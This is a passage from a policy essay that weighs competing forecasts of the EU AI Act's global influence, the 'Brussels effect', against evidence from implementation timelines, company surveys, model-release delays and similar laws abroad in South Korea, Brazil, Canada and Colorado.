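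Nearly all of the disagreement over regulated products comes from how each side defines the Brussels effect. Both expect manufacturers to change what they sell worldwide, but Engler gives this less weight because foreigners will help write the standards. The definitions also explain much of the disagreement over foreign governments, since Engler did not count laws that the Act merely inspired.

Some of the remaining contrast is only in wording, since the effect can be both "limited", as Engler calls it, and "likely", as Siegmann and Anderljung do. Engler was judging how far the whole Act would spread, compared with politicians' hopes for a global standard, while Siegmann and Anderljung were judging whether parts of it would spread at all. They also concede that the Act looks less likely to spread than one would expect from the AI industry in general, because so many of the uses it classes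 as high-risk are regional or governmental.

A common definition would not settle the arguments about chatbot notices, risk management or local software built on a shared model, because those depend on what companies do and what it costs them. Engler would still expect a larger Brussels effect on chatbots than Siegmann and Anderljung do.

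## Have companies and governments outside the EU followed the Act?

The duties that Engler argued about most with Siegmann and Anderljung do not yet apply. The EU planned to apply the Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, from August 2026, but postponed them two months beforehand through the Digital Omnibus on AI. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for these systems and August 2028 for AI in products. Raposo, a legal scholar, considers the high-risk rules excessive and thinks the Omnibus changed little except the timing.

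Other parts of the Act already apply. The first eight bans took effect in February 2025, and a ninth follows in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) gives August 2025 as the start date for the duties on general-purpose models and 2 August 2026 for the duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot. The Omnibus also gave companies until 2 December 2026 to mark AI-generated content, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

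| Start | Rules |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Eight bans, including social scoring |
| August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | Transparency duties, including the chatbot notice |
| December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content, after a grace period; ban on "nudification" apps |
| December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products |

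The Act does not yet require hiring vendors to provide human oversight, even for clients in Paris, so nobody can yet observe whether they withhold it from clients in Ohio. Engler's forecast that foreigners would help shape the technical standards is also hard to judge. In October 2026, Okoro and Radeljić still wrote that these standards "may eventually help organisations demonstrate conformity". If anything, the postponement gives foreign companies more time to influence them.

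### Companies that cite the Act

The widest survey of company behaviour is Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), which covers 2,972 companies. The researchers favoured large firms and gave more weight to industries where AI poses greater risks to workers. A language model read each company's public reports, policies and web pages and filled in a questionnaire wherever it found an explicit answer. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries.

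Only 13% of the companies said they aligned their AI strategy with a formal governance framework, and 53% of those named the EU AI Act. Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, a Euronews article on the same data, reports that 47% of the companies naming the Act are headquartered outside the EU. By these percentages, about 205 companies named the Act, and about 96 of them, or some 3% of the whole sample, were based outside the EU. The Foundation calls the effect visible but "not yet broad-based".

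The article opens by claiming that nearly half the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it. That does not follow from their being headquartered outside the EU, because the Act also binds foreign firms for the systems they sell there, as the article later explains. Privacy Laws & Business distinguishes this legal reach from other countries copying the law. American companies account for 35% of the non-EU firms that cite the Act, and the article attributes much of North American interest to technology and healthcare firms with substantial business in the EU. Many of them are probably preparing for a law that will bind part of their business.

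A company can cite a law without changing its products. The survey would record a company that rebuilt its hiring software worldwide in much the same way as one that added a paragraph to its annual report, so it is weak evidence for a de facto Brussels effect.

The survey is more informative about the kinds of governance that companies report. Hajdari reports that non-EU firms that cite the Act do better than EU firms on AI strategy, board oversight and openness about data. A company can set these up once, at headquarters, so the finding fits Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast that companies would often use the same risk management worldwide. But large technology firms might have had a strategy and a board committee without the Act.

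Human oversight is much rarer. Only 12.4% of all the companies report a policy to ensure that a human oversees their AI systems, and according to Hajdari, nearly half of those have not worked out how to do it in practice. The figure fits Engler's forecast that companies would skimp on oversight. But it includes European companies and was collected before the oversight duty begins, so it is better evidence of the cost of oversight than of the Act's reach.

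*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in the Belgian newspaper The Brussels Times, gives a more hopeful reading of the same data. It argues that running separate AI governance systems for different markets may be too complex and risky for global companies, which is close to Siegmann and Anderljung's view of risk management. But it acknowledges that some American firms redesigned only their European services under earlier EU digital laws.

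The Commission also invites companies from Europe and beyond to prepare early through a voluntary scheme, the AI Pact. More than 230 companies have signed its pledges, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's open data portal. The pledges include mapping a company's AI systems and ensuring human oversight. If the signatories also keep the pledges outside Europe, this would count against Engler's forecast on oversight, but the number of signatures doesn't show whether they do.

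### Different texts for different regions

Companies' published documents offer some direct evidence of differentiation. In *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 related documents from 11 developers in five countries. They compared each version of a policy, sentence by sentence, with the one before it and matched the edits to product launches and regulatory events.

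One of the documents they found is a separate OpenAI privacy policy for Europe. Companies write privacy policies mostly to comply with data protection law, so this is evidence about the GDPR more than the AI Act. Still, it shows a company writing different texts for different regions even in data protection, where the Brussels effect has been strongest. That supports Siegmann and Anderljung's doubt about chatbot notices, since a company can vary a notice on its website by region about as easily as a privacy policy.

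Tao and colleagues also found that developers sometimes replace the name of a particular law with a broader phrase. A company may therefore follow a law it no longer mentions, which is another reason to be careful with citation counts. They also found that regulatory pressure often changes policies only after a delay. Their documents end in August 2025, the month the first duties for general-purpose models began, so they could hardly reflect much of the Act's influence.

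The chatbot notice requirement has applied for only four months. Engler expected websites to show the notice to everyone, but this is hard to test because the Act does not require a notice where it is already obvious that the user is dealing with an AI. A chatbot that shows no notice to a customer in Ohio may not show one in Paris either.

Similarly, a developer that marks all the images and text its AI generates worldwide may be doing so because of China's rules as much as the EU's. China has required both visible labels and hidden ones in the file's metadata since September 2025, as Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO note.

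### General-purpose models

The adopted Act has rules for general-purpose models. Siegmann and Anderljung had thought a Brussels effect was plausible for some of these models. The EU has published a code of practice that developers can sign to show compliance. Hajdari reports that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have aligned themselves with parts of the code to keep their access to the European market.

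Bradford described this market pull, but it does not yet amount to a de facto effect. The code helps developers meet the duties that come with offering models in the EU. Users elsewhere benefit if a measure changes the model itself and the developer sells them the same model, but not if the developer only adds a filter or a contract term for European customers.

Signing the code has not guaranteed compliance even in Europe. The Act requires developers to publish a summary of the data they trained a model on. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, by the European think tank Open Future, criticises three signatories for releasing new models without publishing one. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, found that many of the existing summaries were vague or incomplete. Google, for instance, published one document for a whole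 family of models, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries that revealed differences between models.

Anyone in the world can read these summaries, so in that respect they do have a reach beyond the EU. Engler predicted a minor effect of this kind for the EU's database of high-risk systems, and his worry that it might contain too little information also applies to the summaries.

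#### Does the Act keep models out of Europe?

A company can also respond to EU rules by keeping a product out of the EU, an option missing from the formula that compares one version with two. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from GovAI, the research centre where Anderljung worked in 2022, examined how often this happened with 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. Its researchers used public sources to work out why some models were released late in Europe or not at all.

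*GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that about 11% of the models studied reached the EU late or not at all, compared with 7% in the United Kingdom. The GDPR accounted for most of the regulatory delays, and the researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. Euronews (2026), however, lists the AI Act among the laws that companies most often cite for delays. Both accounts can be true, because companies may cite a law that did not cause the delay. The British figure also fits the researchers' explanation, since Britain kept a version of the GDPR but has no equivalent of the AI Act.

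Nearly nine in ten models reached the EU without a delay. This supports Siegmann and Anderljung's assumption that the European market is too valuable for developers to abandon, at least under the rules in force so far. The GovAI researchers cautioned that enforcement of the AI Act could still create barriers.

### Suppliers outside Europe

EU rules can also affect companies through their customers. Okoro and Radeljić examined how this might work for banks and technology firms in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. The Act may apply directly to a firm in Lagos if a European lender relies on a credit score the firm produces. Another firm may fall outside the Act but still have to answer a European client's questionnaire, accept audits, or supply evidence about its testing and human oversight. A bank that uses its own fraud detection tool only in Kenya may face neither the Act nor these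 client demands.

Microsoft's GDPR demands on its suppliers worked in much the same way. For the AI Act, though, Okoro and Radeljić relied on legal texts, documents and imagined business cases, so they describe how clients' demands are likely to spread the Act's rules but don't measure how many firms have changed. These demands matter for Engler's argument because they can reach small local developers. But a supplier could still meet a client's demands for only the system that client buys, as the hiring vendor in Engler's example would.

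### Few governments have copied the Act

In 2025, Anda Bologa of the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington found few governments following the EU. Britain, Japan, Singapore, Australia and New Zealand had chosen lighter approaches, relying on existing laws, sector guidance or voluntary frameworks. Peru had passed two AI laws that resemble the EU's, but analysts doubted it could enforce them. Norway was adopting the Act itself, but it adopts much EU market law as a member of the European Economic Area.

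The laws and bills that do resemble the Act have borrowed different things from it.

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect in 2026. It shares the EU's language of risk and transparency and has a category of "high-impact" systems, but developers only have to file a risk review with a ministry, and outside certification is optional. The law has no outright bans like the EU's, and its maximum fine is 30 million won (about €21,000), compared with €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover in the EU. South Korea kept part of the EU Act's structure but made the duties much lighter, which is nearly the reverse of what Siegmann and Anderljung expected.

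**Brazil** has come closer to following the Act. Its 2023 bill sorts AI into excessive, high and lower risk. It also tries to protect fundamental rights more strongly than the EU does, as Almada noted in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (2025). The Senate approved the bill in late 2024 and sent it to the lower house, where it was still pending when Bologa wrote. Siegmann and Anderljung thought this kind of copying was the most likely, but industry had already persuaded lawmakers to weaken some of the bill's high-risk rules.

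**Canada** proposed an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022. Bologa counted it and Brazil's bill as the two main efforts to follow the EU's risk-based model, but the Canadian bill had lapsed in January 2025, when Parliament was prorogued.

**Colorado** adopted a law in 2024 that American lawyers have described as influenced by the EU, according to Almada. It requires developers and users of high-impact systems to guard against discrimination and be transparent in areas such as employment and housing. The legislature borrowed something like the Act's high-risk duties without the rest of the Act. But Colorado is a single state, and the federal government has pushed back against European regulation.

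Overall, the response outside the EU has been closer to Engler's forecast than to the hopes of EU politicians. It does not refute Siegmann and Anderljung, who expected only parts of the Act to spread and doubted that the United States or China would copy it. Brazil's bill also counts under their broader definition of the Brussels effect, while Engler would ask whether the EU market had pushed Brazil into it.

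There is little sign so far that exporters are lobbying for EU-style laws at home, which Bradford's theory predicts they will do. In Brazil, industry pressed for weaker rules. But companies have not yet had to comply with the EU's duties for high-risk AI, so few have costly compliance systems that they would want their local competitors to match. This could change after December 2027.

#### Pressure on poorer countries

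By contrast, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* that the EU uses access to its market to press poorer countries into adopting its digital rules. It calls this "regulatory imperialism" and says the rules burden local firms and drain scarce government resources. It urges these countries not to adopt EU-style AI law wholesale.

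Most of the evidence concerns the GDPR. Kenya, for example, borrowed heavily from the GDPR for its data protection law, with the EU's support. ITIF complains that Kenya, India, Brazil and South Africa all adopted similar rules but had not received the adequacy decisions that would let European data flow to them freely. Argentina and Uruguay were the only countries in the Global South to receive any of the 16 decisions ITIF counted.

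If ITIF is right about why these countries copied the GDPR, there is some reason to expect less copying of the AI Act, since the 2021 proposal offered no reward like an adequacy decision. Poorer countries might still feel pressure through trade, aid or European customers, but ITIF shows much less of that pressure with AI than with the GDPR.

### Why the Act is harder to copy than the GDPR

Some explanations scholars have offered since 2022 concern the law itself. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, start from the EU's limited powers. The EU can't pass a general law simply to protect fundamental rights, so it based the AI Act on its power to regulate the single market and used the methods of product safety law. Those methods treat a risk as the likelihood of an event multiplied by its severity, which works reasonably well for a lift that may fall but less well for harm to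 someone's dignity, or for many small intrusions that add up to a serious one.

Almada and Radu nevertheless expected the Act to spread. They worried that other countries would copy a law that they thought protected rights poorly, and that the EU would then find it harder to improve the standard through treaties. They saw this happening in the negotiations over the Council of Europe's AI convention, which the EU was trying to model on the Act. Few countries have copied the Act so far. Switzerland rejected the EU's approach but plans to adopt the convention, so it may take on some of the EU's ideas indirectly.

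A year later, Almada was more doubtful about the Act's influence. If the Act protects rights weakly, a company that complies with it may not satisfy a stricter law elsewhere, so it has less reason to use the EU version everywhere. The Act may therefore not meet Siegmann and Anderljung's condition that EU rules be stricter than others. Almada also pointed out that many governments lack the experts to administer such a law, and that some want to show their independence from the EU.

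Ugo Pagallo of the University of Turin blames the law's complexity. The Act combines product safety checks, tests of fundamental rights and voluntary codes in what he calls a "patchwork effect" (quoted by CEPA). This counts against Bradford's argument that detailed EU laws make convenient templates. A small administration can copy a long text more easily than it can apply it, which seems to be Peru's problem.

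Bologa adds that the Act makes companies pay for compliance before they can sell anything, while many governments see more benefit than risk in AI. She overstates the cost when she says start-ups must pay auditors, since developers can usually do the conformity assessment themselves. But a government trying to build its own AI industry may still want to avoid the paperwork, as South Korea's mix of light duties, tax breaks and research funds suggests.

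Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, doubts that one-way export of EU rules is the right model. He argues that when regulators are all unsure how to handle a new technology, they tend to watch one another, try different rules and copy selectively. He thinks there is enough uncertainty about AI for this to happen, and that the Act's open-ended procedures leave room for it. South Korea and Brazil have taken different parts of the Act, as this view would lead one to expect, and on the same view the EU should learn from them in turn.

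Some influence has gone the other way. The Act's definition of an AI system draws on one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. Crum also reports that by 2025, pressure from Washington and similar pressure from European companies and politicians had led the Commission to consider pausing the Act. The Omnibus then postponed the Act's main duties. Engler predicted foreign influence on the technical standards, but this influence came at least partly from political pressure, which is hard to call mutual learning.
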